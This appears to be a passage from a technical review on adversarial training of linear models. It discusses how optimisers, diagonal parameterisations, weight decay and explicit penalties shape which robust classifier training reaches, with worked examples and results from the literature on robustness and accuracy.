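Adding layers does not in itself change which classifier gradient descent converges to. In a fully connected linear network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, and the size of the smallest parameters that produce a given linear classifier w depends only on ‖w‖₂. Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists these networks as still maximising the ℓ2 margin in ordinary training. Lyu and Zhu proved that adversarial training of deep linear networks on separable data converges to the maximum-margin direction of the clean data, which is also the limit for a plain linear model under ℓ2 attacks.

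Depth does matter in diagonal networks. If each weight is a product of L parameters, Σⱼ|wⱼ|^(2/L) determines the size of the smallest parameters that produce w. With L = 1 this is the squared ℓ2 norm, and with L = 2 it is the ℓ1 norm. With L = 3 the exponent is 2/3, which favours sparse weights even more strongly. The same formula applies to the Fourier coefficients of a convolutional network with L layers.

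Exponents below 1 create a new difficulty because the problem then has local optima that gradient descent may never leave. Suppose each weight is the cube of one parameter, wⱼ = uⱼ³, so it can still take any value. For the point (2, 1), gradient descent with very small steps and positive starting values ends up using only the feature with the larger product of starting value and feature size after the attack subtracts ε from that size.

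If the second parameter starts 2.5 times as large as the first, ordinary training converges to the second feature, because 1 × 2.5 is greater than 2 × 1, and the ℓ∞ margin is 1. Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 converges to the first feature, because 1.5 × 1 is greater than 0.5 × 2.5, and the margin is 2. If the second parameter starts four times as large, adversarial training also produces the worse classifier, however long it runs. With squares instead of cubes, the first feature would eventually dominate from any positive start.

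The loss also affects the implicit bias. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies regression on clean data and finds that, as the initial parameter values approach zero, even deep diagonal networks minimise a modified ℓ1 norm. The exponent 2/L applies to losses such as the exponential, under which the parameters grow without bound.

### Architecture and optimiser together

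An architecture that helps with one optimiser may have no effect with another. *Flavors of Margin* shows that on clean data, steepest descent on a homogeneous network favours a large margin relative to the size of the parameters in the optimiser's norm. In a diagonal network, parameters with a small ℓq norm produce weights with a small Σⱼ|wⱼ|^(q/2). For gradient descent, q = 2 and this sum is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. For sign descent, q is infinite and so is q/2, so it favours weights with a small ℓ∞ norm with or without the diagonal parameterisation.

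Tsilivis and colleagues expect a similar rule to hold for adversarial training but call this a leap of faith. For the point (2, 1) with ε = 0.5 and all the diagonal parameters starting at the same small value, the updates are simple enough to follow directly and lead to these directions and ℓ∞ margins.

| Model | Gradient descent | Coordinate descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear | (3, 1), 1.75 | (1, 0), 2 | (1, 1), 1.5 |
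| Diagonal | (1, 0), 2 | (1, 0), 2 | (1, 1), 1.5 |

Switching to the diagonal network raises the margin under gradient descent but has no effect under the other two optimisers. Adam behaves much like one of these, sign descent, for most of a typical run on separable data, so someone who chooses a diagonal network to resist ℓ∞ attacks could lose the benefit by training it with Adam.

For linear models, whether a change counts as a new architecture or a new optimiser depends partly on how it is described. The formula for the rate of change of wⱼ contains only the weight, its gradient and the constant a. A programmer could apply that rule directly to a plain linear model and, with small enough steps, get the same sequence of classifiers without a diagonal network, in which case the change would count as a new optimiser. In most deep networks the two are easier to tell apart, because a new architecture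 usually also changes which functions the model can express. But this change in expressiveness makes it harder to attribute a difference in robustness to implicit bias.

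## Is adversarial training itself a penalty on the weights?

In linear regression, adversarial training is nearly a penalty on the weights. The worst-case squared error contains the dual norm of the weights, and minimising this error often gives almost the same model as an explicit penalty. But the strength of the built-in penalty depends on how well the model fits the data, and in classification it can fall almost to zero.

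### The worst case in linear regression

A linear regression model predicts a number, ⟨w,x⟩, and its loss is usually the squared error (y − ⟨w,x⟩)². An attack can move the prediction by up to ε‖w‖p* in either direction, and moving it away from y does the most harm. The worst-case loss is therefore

(|y − ⟨w,x⟩| + ε‖w‖p*)².

Multiplying this out and averaging over the training examples gives

mean squared error + 2ε‖w‖p* × (mean absolute error) + ε²‖w‖p*².

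The lasso and ridge regression minimise losses similar to the adversarial loss. The lasso adds λ‖w‖₁ to the mean squared error, which corresponds to ℓ∞ attacks, and ridge regression adds λ‖w‖₂², which corresponds to ℓ2 attacks. The main difference is that λ is constant, while the attack multiplies the norm by the mean absolute error, which changes with w.

Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared the methods on data from 442 diabetes patients. The models predicted disease progression from ten variables, such as age, body mass index and blood pressure. As ε grew, ℓ∞ adversarial training set more and more weights to exactly zero, and its weights followed almost the same paths as the lasso's. ℓ2 adversarial training resembled ridge regression, except that all its weights dropped to zero at about ε = 0.3, whereas ridge regression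 only shrinks them gradually.

A later paper explains both observations. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved that zero weights are optimal exactly when ε is at least ‖Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖p / Σᵢ|yᵢ|. They also gave conditions under which the attack term becomes an ordinary penalty. Every feature must have mean zero, every target must be positive, and the weights must be small enough that no prediction can exceed its target. Each absolute error is then simply y − ⟨w,x⟩, and because the predictions average to zero, the mean absolute error equals the mean target ȳ. The objective becomes

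mean squared error + 2εȳ‖w‖p* + ε²‖w‖p*².

The added terms depend only on the norm and increase with it, so the lasso (for ℓ∞ attacks) or ridge regression (for ℓ2 attacks) gives the same solution for some value of λ. There is no general formula for that λ. If the features are distributed symmetrically around zero, the equivalence holds approximately without the other conditions.

### An exact fit below a threshold

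When there are more features than examples, many weight vectors usually fit the training data exactly. The one with the smallest norm is the minimum-norm interpolator. Ridge regression approaches the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator as λ goes to zero, and the lasso can approach the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator, but neither fits the data exactly at any positive λ.

The 2022 paper proved that adversarial training returns the interpolator with the smallest dual norm at every ε below some positive threshold, provided that the examples' feature vectors are linearly independent. The 2023 paper gave the exact threshold, 1/(m · maxᵢ|αᵢ|), where m is the number of examples and α maximises Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ subject to ‖Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ‖p ≤ 1.

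For the single regression example used earlier, x = (1, 2) with target 1, the threshold under an ℓ∞ attack is 2. Adversarial training gives the weights (0, 0.5) and predicts exactly 1 at any ε below 2, but gives zero weights and predicts 0 at any ε above 2. The lasso's prediction is 1 − λ/4, which falls linearly from 1 to 0 as λ rises from 0 to 4. With more than one example, there is usually an intermediate range of ε where adversarial training gives neither the exact fit nor zero weights.

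The sudden change comes from the absolute value in the loss. Suppose we start from an exact fit and shrink the weights slightly, which creates a small prediction error r and reduces the penalty by an amount proportional to r. In the lasso, the error adds only r² to the loss, so a small enough shrinkage always lowers the total. In adversarial training, the error adds about 2ε‖w‖p* · r, which is also proportional to r. If ε is small enough, this increase exceeds the reduction in the penalty and the exact fit remains optimal.

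Ribeiro and colleagues confirmed the formula on synthetic data with 60 examples and 200 features, where the training error fell abruptly to zero at the predicted radius. Below that radius, the choice of ε makes no difference to the solution. In the ℓ2 case, gradient descent on clean data reaches the same solution through its implicit bias if it starts from zero.

This equivalence doesn't show that the interpolator is robust on new data. When the targets are noisy, an exact fit reproduces the noise at every training point, and an attacker may be able to move a new input onto one of those points. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) proved that this makes exact fits suboptimal under attack when the model must learn a general smooth function. More data can make these fits less robust, because more noisy points come within the attacker's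 reach. Their theorem assumes a fixed number of features, so it doesn't cover linear models with more features than examples. But they cite a 2021 result by Donhauser and colleagues that, in linear models, the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator also has a higher error under attack than regularised versions.

### Choosing the radius without knowing the noise

A good value of λ for the lasso depends on the noise in the targets. Suppose yᵢ = ⟨w*,xᵢ⟩ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is noise. The standard guarantee for the lasso requires λ to be more than three times the largest absolute entry of (1/m) Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ. If the noise is ten times larger, this lower bound on λ is ten times larger too.

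Ribeiro and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for ℓ∞ adversarial training, in which ε must exceed

3 ‖Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ‖∞ / Σᵢ|eᵢ|.

Multiplying the noise by ten no longer changes the ε required, because the factor cancels. In the expanded loss, noisier targets raise the mean absolute error, which automatically strengthens the penalty. With Gaussian noise and bounded features, an ε proportional to √(ln d / m) is enough, where d is the number of features. The bound on the prediction error is then of the same order as the lasso's.

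They tested the rule by predicting a trait of wheat from its genes. Since the real noise was unknown, they used random Gaussian numbers instead. The model performed about as well as a lasso with λ tuned by cross-validation, which compares settings on held-out data.

This rule is designed for accuracy on clean data. It shrinks ε as the dataset grows, but a real attacker doesn't get weaker when the designer collects more examples. With enough data, the recommended ε is also above the interpolation threshold, so the guarantee doesn't apply to exact fits.

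Neither property is unique to adversarial training. The square-root lasso, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the square root of the mean squared error, also needs no estimate of the noise. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, placed the two methods at opposite ends of one family. In adversarial training, the attacker can perturb every example by up to ε. In the rest of the family, the attacker has a shared budget and can spend more of it on some examples than on others. If the budget limits the mean of the squared perturbation sizes to ε², the worst-case loss is

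(√(mean squared error) + ε‖w‖p*)²,

which for ℓ∞ perturbations is the square of the square-root lasso's objective. Stefansson and colleagues proved that no method in the family needs to know the noise level, and that with more features than examples, each fits the data exactly below a threshold. The threshold for the square-root lasso is at least as high as for the others. An explicit penalty of constant strength can therefore produce the same abrupt change, if the designer adds it to the root of the squared error.

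### Why classification is different

Even when a regression model fits the data exactly, its worst-case loss is ε²‖w‖p*², so a better fit can't remove the attack term. In classification it can, because the loss tends to zero as the classifier's scores grow.

Under the logistic loss, the strength of the penalty from one example is ε times the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label after the attack. For the point (2, 1) with label +1, weights (2, 1) and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5, that probability is 2.9% and the strength is about 0.015. Doubling the weights lowers the strength to about 0.0005.

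For the exponential loss, the attack multiplies every term by the same factor, so

ln(robust loss) = ln(clean loss) + ε‖w‖p*.

This penalty has constant strength, but it applies to the logarithm of the loss. In a direction with ℓp margin γ, the logarithm of the clean loss eventually falls by γ for each unit of dual norm, while the penalty adds ε. If ε is below γ, the weights still grow forever and the optimiser still influences their direction. Weight decay, by contrast, adds its penalty to the loss itself. The loss can't fall below zero, so the growing penalty eventually stops the weights from growing.

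Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, tested whether tuning the strength λ of an ℓ2 penalty could make up for a different training radius ε. They calculated the errors of linear classifiers on Gaussian data under ℓ2 attacks, in the limit of many features and examples. Even when they chose the λ with the lowest clean error for each ratio of examples to features, the error still depended on ε.

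The first-order conditions suggest why. Let ŵ be the final weights and c = ε‖ŵ‖₂. Then ŵ also solves an ordinary training problem with a stronger ℓ2 penalty and each example's loss shifted to loss(y⟨w,x⟩ − c). Tuning λ can offset the stronger penalty, but generally not the shift. Under the logistic loss, an example with a score y⟨w,x⟩ of 3 normally has about 5% as much influence on the weights as one with a score of −3. With c = 2, this rises to 27%, so correctly classified examples count for more relative to misclassified ones. Under the exponential loss, the shift multiplies every example's influence by the same factor, so a suitable λ can cancel it.

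The effect of the training radius may be small when data are plentiful. Tanner and colleagues also proved that if all features are of one type, the differences in clean and robust error between training radii shrink at least as fast as the ratio of features to examples. This result doesn't extend to data that mix robust and non-robust features.

When ε is small, they found that the robust objective is close to

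clean loss + λ₁‖w‖ + λ₂‖w‖²,

where the norm is the dual of the attack's norm. For ℓ2 attacks, the unsquared term doesn't produce sparse weights as the lasso's penalty does. The approximation has the same two kinds of term as the expanded regression loss, and its coefficients likewise depend on the fitted model, so a designer can't simply write them down before training. Minimising it reproduced the true learning curves only qualitatively.

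### A ridge penalty that changes during training

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, followed the built-in penalty step by step in linear regression with Gaussian inputs. The algorithm was stochastic gradient descent on the ℓ2-robust loss, using a new example at every step. When errors are Gaussian, the mean absolute error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the root-mean-square error. With q equal to ‖w‖₂ divided by the root-mean-square error on clean data, the average update is that of ridge regression with

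step size = η(1 + 0.80εq) and λ = (ε² + 0.80ε/q) / (1 + 0.80εq),

where η is the step size that the designer set and λ multiplies ‖w‖₂²/2 in a loss of half the squared error. For ε = 0.5, the formulas give these values.

| q | Step size | Ridge penalty λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04η | 4.08 |
| 1 | 1.40η | 0.46 |
| 10 | 4.99η | 0.06 |

The penalty is strong when the errors are large compared with the weights. As the fit improves, the penalty weakens and the steps get longer. The randomness of the updates differs slightly from that of ridge regression, but Sabelli proved that over a fixed training time, this difference changes the predicted error and squared weight norm by at most a constant times ε².

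If q converges, the weights converge to the ridge solution for the final value of λ. In a direction where the inputs have variance v, that solution keeps a share v/(v + λ) of the true weight. The proof assumes that q converges, and Sabelli's simulations support this assumption.

With noiseless targets, features of variance 1 and very small steps, there are again two thresholds. Up to ε = 0.80, the final penalty is zero and training recovers the true weights. At ε = 1, λ is 1 and every weight is half its true size. From ε = 1.25, all the weights are zero. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020) had already found that, above this second threshold, the best robust model has the same error with and without an attack, which is true of any model with zero weights.

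With a larger constant step size, the random updates keep the error above zero, so some penalty remains even when ε is below 0.80. Its final strength then depends on both the step size and the threat model.

### The same penalty in kernel methods

Kernel methods extend these results to nonlinear functions by applying a linear model to a large, possibly infinite, set of features computed from the input. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) let the attacker perturb these features instead of the input. The worst-case loss is then (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the weights on the features.

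Their algorithm minimises this loss by solving a series of kernel ridge regressions. After each one, it updates λ and gives each example a new weight. The update formulas work out as

λ = ε² + ε × (mean absolute error) / ‖f‖ and example weight = 1 + ε‖f‖ / |y − f(x)|.

The formula for λ matches the numerator of Sabelli's ridge penalty, except that it uses the actual mean absolute error instead of its Gaussian value. The weight on each example grows as its error shrinks, which pulls examples that are already fitted closely even closer to an exact fit.

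With ε proportional to 1/√m, the method adapts to the noise. If σ is the noise size and R is the norm of the true function, the method's error bound at the training inputs is proportional to σR/√m. Kernel ridge regression has a bound of the same order only if the designer knows σ/R and sets λ accordingly. Otherwise, its bound is proportional to (σ² + R²)/√m, which is about ten times larger when σ is a tenth of R.

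Ribeiro and colleagues also attacked models that predict the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish. The table gives the share of the variation each model explained. A negative value means a constant prediction would have done better.

| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack, 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, tuned λ | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature attack, default ε | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
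| Feature attack, ε = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| ℓ∞ attack on the inputs | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Training with feature attacks gave better robustness than training against ℓ∞ attacks on the inputs, perhaps because the feature version is easier to optimise. The comparison with ridge regression is less conclusive because its λ was tuned by cross-validation for clean accuracy, and a larger λ might also have improved robustness.

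### Explicit or implicit?

The attack term is part of the training problem, so it isn't implicit regularisation. It also differs from a standard explicit penalty, because the threat model fixes its norm and its strength depends on the fit. In their 2023 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that adversarial training departs from the usual setting, in which the objective splits into a loss and a penalty.

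In practice, it matters whether the objective alone determines the solution or the algorithm also affects it. On the regression example x = (1, 2) with target 1, gradient descent on clean data ends at (0.2, 0.4) when it starts at zero and at (0.6, 0.2) when it starts at (1, 1). Under an ℓ2 attack with any positive ε below √5, the robust loss has a single minimum at (0.2, 0.4), so the starting point and optimiser no longer matter if training reaches it. They can still matter in classification. For example, on the point (2, 1), gradient descent and coordinate descent approach different directions under the same ℓ∞ attack.

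Even in regression, reaching the minimum can take a long time. Once the model fits the example almost exactly, only the attack terms move it towards (0.2, 0.4), and their pull is proportional to ε². With ε = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent takes about 17,000 steps to halve the remaining distance. A much shorter run from (1, 1) would therefore end close to (0.6, 0.2), where clean training ends, rather than near the minimum of the robust objective.

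## When does an explicit penalty override the algorithm?

An explicit penalty can make the choice of optimiser irrelevant. If a designer adds λ‖w‖₂² to the robust loss of a linear model and trains to convergence, gradient descent, coordinate descent and sign descent reach the same classifier. This is the strongest objection to the view that the algorithm determines the classifier, but it depends on conditions that common forms of weight decay don't always meet.

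### One minimiser for every optimiser

The robust loss plus the penalty λ‖w‖₂² has only one minimiser. For a fixed perturbation, the usual losses are convex in w, so the loss halfway between two weight vectors is at most the average of their losses. The robust loss is the largest of these losses over all allowed perturbations, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. The penalty is strictly convex, so its value halfway between two different weight vectors is below the average of its values at those vectors. If two different weight vectors shared the lowest total, the point halfway between them would have a lower total, which is impossible.

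One example is training on the point (2, 1) with label +1, using the exponential loss and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5. Without a penalty, coordinate descent, gradient descent and sign descent reach ℓ∞ margins of 2, 1.75 and 1.5. With a penalty of weight λ = 0.1, all three converge to about (1.13, 0.38), which has a margin of 1.75. The penalty therefore increases the margin for sign descent but reduces it for coordinate descent.

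The argument requires all of the following:

- The loss is convex in the parameters that the optimiser trains. This holds for the weights of a linear model but usually not for the parameters of a network.
- The penalty is strictly convex. The ℓ1 norm is not, so ties remain possible, as with the training point (2, 2).
- The penalty is part of the loss whose gradient the optimiser uses.
- The strength λ is positive and the same for every optimiser.
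- The optimiser converges to the minimum and runs long enough to get there. Sign descent with a constant step size, for example, keeps jumping around it.

### What happens as the penalty shrinks

On robustly separable data, the penalised weights grow without limit as λ approaches zero. Their direction approaches the one with the largest ratio of worst-case score to norm, because small differences in this ratio affect the loss more as the weights grow. Steepest descent without a penalty maximises the same ratio, but with the optimiser's norm instead of the penalty's. If the two norms match, a vanishing penalty leads to the direction that the optimiser would have reached without it.

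*Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (Ji, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general link between the path of gradient descent on clean data and the path of the lowest-loss weights at each ℓ2 norm, which doesn't depend on the training algorithm. If either path converges to a direction, the other converges to the same one. The proof uses the fact that, until gradient descent's weights reach norm B, a sufficiently small step never moves them farther from the lowest-loss weights of norm B. The shared direction has the largest margin under losses with exponential tails, but it can have a poor margin under losses that fall more slowly. The theorem assumes a differentiable loss, so it doesn't directly cover ℓ∞ attacks.

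When the norms differ, even a tiny penalty changes the limit. On the point (2, 1) with ε = 0.5, gradient descent alone approaches the direction (3, 1), but adding λ‖w‖₁ with any small positive λ changes the final direction to (1, 0). Gradient descent first increases both weights until the loss is about as small as λ. The penalty then shrinks the second weight at a rate proportional to λ. With a step size of 1, that weight reaches zero after about 200 steps if λ = 0.01, but after about five million if λ = 10⁻⁶. A run of 100,000 steps with the weaker penalty would still end near the direction (3, 1).

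### Are penalised solutions equivalent to trained ones?

Vilucchio and colleagues state that studying penalised robust solutions is equivalent to studying what first-order algorithms return, with the penalty strength λ falling as training time grows. The results they cite support this in the limit of zero penalty and infinite training time, for separable data, exponential-tailed losses and matching norms. The equivalence also holds when the attack exceeds the dataset's margin, because the unpenalised loss then has a single minimiser. Every convergent optimiser reaches that minimiser, and the penalised solution approaches it as the penalty shrinks to zero.

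It does not hold in general for a positive λ and a finite stopping time. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compare the two paths for smooth convex losses. When each stopping time is paired with a suitable penalty strength, the ratio of the two solutions' ℓ2 norms is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between the solutions is at most 45 degrees. This guarantee is loose, since 45 degrees is also the angle between the limits of coordinate descent and sign descent in the example above. It also doesn't directly apply to the robust loss under ℓ∞ attacks, because that loss isn't smooth.

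Linear regression on clean data shows how the paths of gradient descent and ridge regression differ. With uncorrelated features and plenty of data, gradient descent starting from zero learns a share 1 − e^(−vt) of the true weight on a feature with variance v by time t. Ridge regression with penalty λ learns a share v/(v + λ). Suppose one feature has 100 times the variance of another, and we choose t and λ so that both methods learn 99% of the weight on the stronger feature. Gradient descent then learns 4.5% of the weight on the weaker feature, while ridge regression learns about 50%.

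The algorithm can do better than the explicit penalty. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues proved in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) that, on clean data, the excess error of suitably stopped gradient descent is always at most a constant multiple of ridge regression's. On some problems, even with the best penalty strength λ, ridge regression's error shrinks more slowly than gradient descent's by a power of the sample size.

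In the comparisons where Vilucchio and colleagues tuned λ for each norm, they were therefore comparing penalties, and the results don't establish that the corresponding optimisers would rank in the same order. Their fits with a weak fixed penalty are closer to the limit in which the penalty and the optimiser are interchangeable.

### When the unpenalised limit is worse

The distinction matters because the best λ can be well above zero. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) showed in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that this can happen even when every label is correct.

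Donhauser and colleagues studied regression with independent standard Gaussian features and noiseless linear targets, with the true weights scaled to an ℓ2 norm of 1. Training uses clean data, and the ℓ2 attack at test time has ε = 0.4 and can move an input only in directions that leave its true target unchanged. They derived the exact robust error in the limit of many features and examples. With two features per example, their formula gives 0.766 for the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator, which gradient descent converges to, and 0.746 for ridge regression with the best λ. With eight features per example, the errors are 1.090 and 0.999.

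The second comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the best ridge model barely improves on always predicting zero, which gives an error of 1. The interpolator does worse than always predicting zero.

Ridge regression helps because it shrinks the component of the learned weights perpendicular to the true direction, which is the only error this attacker can exploit. The weights can also be too small along the true direction, and ridge regression makes that error worse. With two features per example, raising λ from zero to 0.2 reduces the squared perpendicular component from 0.25 to 0.19 and increases the squared error along the true direction from 0.25 to 0.33. The clean error rises slightly, from 0.50 to 0.52, but the robust error falls.

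Donhauser and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers to resist ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.1, using 1,000 examples with 8,000 features, only the first of which determined the label. Once the classifier labelled every training example correctly under attack, weakening the ridge penalty much further made it substantially worse on new data, both clean and attacked. Running gradient descent for too long without a penalty had the same effect. Restricting the training attacks to perturbations that never change the true label made little difference, so mislabelled training inputs were not the cause.

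Their explanation, which they support with simulations but don't prove, is that a strong penalty keeps the weights small, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line, so training maximises the average worst-case score. The size of each feature's weight is then proportional to how far the size of its average product with the label exceeds ε, and is zero if it doesn't exceed ε. The average product is about 0.8 for the relevant feature and typically about 0.03 for an irrelevant one, so only about a dozen of the 7,999 irrelevant features should keep any weight. As λ approaches zero, training instead maximises the smallest worst-case score. In high dimensions the examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so raising every score requires spreading weight over many features, which increases the ℓ1 norm that the attacker exploits.

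The ridge penalty therefore produces a sparser classifier here, although ridge penalties don't usually favour sparsity. Under ℓ2 attacks, where sparsity gives no protection, the penalty brought almost no benefit.

These experiments compare a penalty only with the limit of gradient descent. Peng and Yang observe that earlier theory of this kind doesn't rule out more robust interpolators. Coordinate descent, which favours a small ℓ1 norm, might do better when only one feature is relevant, but Donhauser and colleagues didn't test it.

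### Early stopping instead of a penalty

Donhauser and colleagues left a proof for early stopping to future work. In *Robust Linear Regression*, Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023) give one for a different setting, gradient descent on clean regression data with unlimited examples. Under ℓ2 attacks of any size, some stopping time gives a robust error at most 1.69 times that of the best linear model. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best stopping time gives the lowest possible error. Stopping at time t is as good, up to a constant factor, as a ridge penalty with λ proportional to 1/t. Training to the end recovers the true weights, which can be far from optimal when the attack is strong.

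For other attacks, every stopping time can be bad. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variance 1 and true weights 0.1 and 1, and the attacker can move the first by 10 or the second by 0.1, or both by less. The best model gives the first feature almost no weight. But because the variances are equal, gradient descent from zero learns both weights at the same relative speed, so their ratio never changes. Its robust error is about 0.91 even at the best stopping time, compared with about 0.036 for the weights (0, 1). A ridge penalty also preserves the ratio, so not every explicit penalty would improve on early stopping here.

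Scetbon and Dohmatob proved that the failure can be arbitrarily large under ℓ∞ attacks too. They propose changing the algorithm to give features different step sizes. If the features are uncorrelated, then for any ℓp attack, some choice of step sizes and stopping time gives an error within 11.3% of the optimum. But the right step sizes depend on the attack and the true weights, so a designer would have to estimate them.

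In noisy classification, a classifier trained with early stopping can be more accurate than any that fits all the training labels. *Benefits of Early Stopping* proves that, for a broad class of problems with more features than examples, gradient descent with the best stopping time needs only polynomially many examples to get close to the lowest possible clean error, while any classifier that fits all the labels needs exponentially many, whichever optimiser found it.

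### Weight decay is not one penalty

Weight decay acts on the parameters, so its effect on the classifier depends on the architecture. In a diagonal network, an ℓ2 penalty on the parameters amounts to an ℓ1 penalty on the classifier.

Weight decay also removes the influence of the starting values in such a network. With very small steps and no penalty, the product u₊u₋ stays constant, but a penalty of λ times the sum of squared parameters makes it shrink as e^(−4λt), where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. If every parameter starts at 10 and λ = 0.01, the product falls from 100 to 0.0001 by t = 345. The ℓ1 preference then appears quickly, although this network could not practically reach it without weight decay.

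In deeper diagonal networks, the starting values can still matter. If each weight is the cube of one parameter, weight decay penalises Σⱼ|wⱼ|^(2/3), which isn't convex. A feature whose parameter is zero stays unused because, for small parameter values, the penalty grows faster than the loss falls.

The effect of weight decay also depends on the optimiser. With plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as an ℓ2 penalty. AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, instead shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step, separately from the gradient. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if AdamW converges on a convex loss, it minimises that loss subject to ‖w‖∞ ≤ 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. On average, Adam changes each weight by at most about one step size, so a weight can't grow further once the shrinkage equals that change.

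With this kind of weight decay, normalised steepest descent in any norm also provably minimises the loss subject to a limit of 1/λ on that norm of the weights, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. The penalty therefore reinforces the optimiser's implicit bias instead of overriding it.

For the point (2, 1) with ε = 0.5, the same nominal strength of 0.1 leads to three different classifiers. The AdamW result assumes a stability constant of zero.

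| Training method | Final weights | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, ℓ2 penalty in the loss | (1.13, 0.38) | 1.75 |
| Diagonal network, ℓ2 penalty on its parameters | (1.81, 0) | 2 |
| Linear model, AdamW | (10, 10) | 1.5 |

The theorem for AdamW assumes full-batch training, a continuously differentiable loss, and a running average of squared gradients that decays no faster than the running average of gradients. The robust loss under ℓ∞ attacks does not fully meet the second assumption because it has kinks where a weight is zero, but the solution in the table is not at a kink.

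The stability constant can also change the result. With the usual value of 10⁻⁸, AdamW's weights settle at about (8.8, 7.1) for λ = 0.1, fairly close to the direction (1, 1). For λ = 0.01 they settle at about (12.4, 4.5), much closer to gradient descent's direction, (3, 1), because the weaker decay lets the weights grow until Adam's updates resemble those of gradient descent.

### Weak penalties act slowly

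A weak penalty, like a weak attack in regression, may not move the weights to the unique minimiser before training ends. In a direction where the gradient of the loss is negligible, a penalty of λ‖w‖₂² multiplies the weights by 1 − 2λη at each step of size η. With λ = 0.0001 and η = 0.1, halving a starting weight in such a direction takes about 35,000 steps. After 10,000 steps, about 82% of it remains, so two runs with different starting values can still produce clearly different classifiers.

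## Which features does a robust linear classifier rely on?

Under ℓ∞ attacks, a robustly trained linear classifier relies mainly on features whose correlation with the label exceeds ε. An attacker can cancel or reverse weaker features, so giving them weight does more harm than good, even if together they predict the label better than any strong feature. The penalty or the optimiser's implicit bias determines how the weight is shared among the stronger features, and in some cases removes the weak ones without any adversarial training.

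### One strong feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple data model in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

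Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04. The strong feature alone predicts the label 95% of the time, and a single weak feature only 51.6% of the time. But averaging all the weak features cancels most of their noise. The average has a standard deviation of 0.01, a quarter of its mean, so its sign matches the label 99.997% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.08 can move every weak feature by 0.08 against the label. Each weak feature's mean changes from 0.04y to −0.04y, so their average predicts the wrong label 99.997% of the time. The strong feature changes by only 8% of its size and keeps its sign.

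Tsipras and colleagues proved that this conflict applies to every classifier, linear or not. A classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against an attack with ε ≥ 2η. With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the limit, with 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

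The 19% comes from cases where the strong feature and the weak features disagree. On clean data this happens in about 5% of examples, and the weak features are right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on only 1% of examples, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases. Under attack, the same kind of disagreement occurs in about 95% of examples, but the strong feature is right. The inputs look just like the clean disagreements, so the classifier still follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

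More training data can't remove this limit, because it applies even to a classifier that knows the data distribution perfectly. For losses that are linear in the features, *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) likewise attributes the whole trade-off to the non-robust features.

### Standard and robust training on this data

The theorem does not determine which classifier training will find. Tsipras and colleagues answered this for a soft-margin support vector machine, which is a linear classifier trained with an ℓ2 penalty and the hinge loss. The hinge loss is zero for scores above 1 and rises linearly below that. They assumed unlimited data, η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975. Standard training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at ε = 2η. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of p, both on clean data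 and under any attack with ε below 1.

Standard training averages the weak features because they are interchangeable and equal weights minimise the ℓ2 penalty. In the example, if the weak features have all the weight and the ℓ2 norm is 1, each weight is 0.01 and the ℓ1 norm is 100. The clean score is typically about 4, and the attack lowers it by 8.

In adversarial training, each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the average score and lets the attacker subtract ε. Once ε exceeds η, the feature lowers the average worst-case score and adds noise, so its best weight is zero. In the example, this threshold is ε = 0.04, half the radius in the theorem. At ε = 0.02, the average of the weak features would still predict the correct label 97.7% of the time under attack, so a robust classifier should use it.

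### Handwritten 5s and 7s

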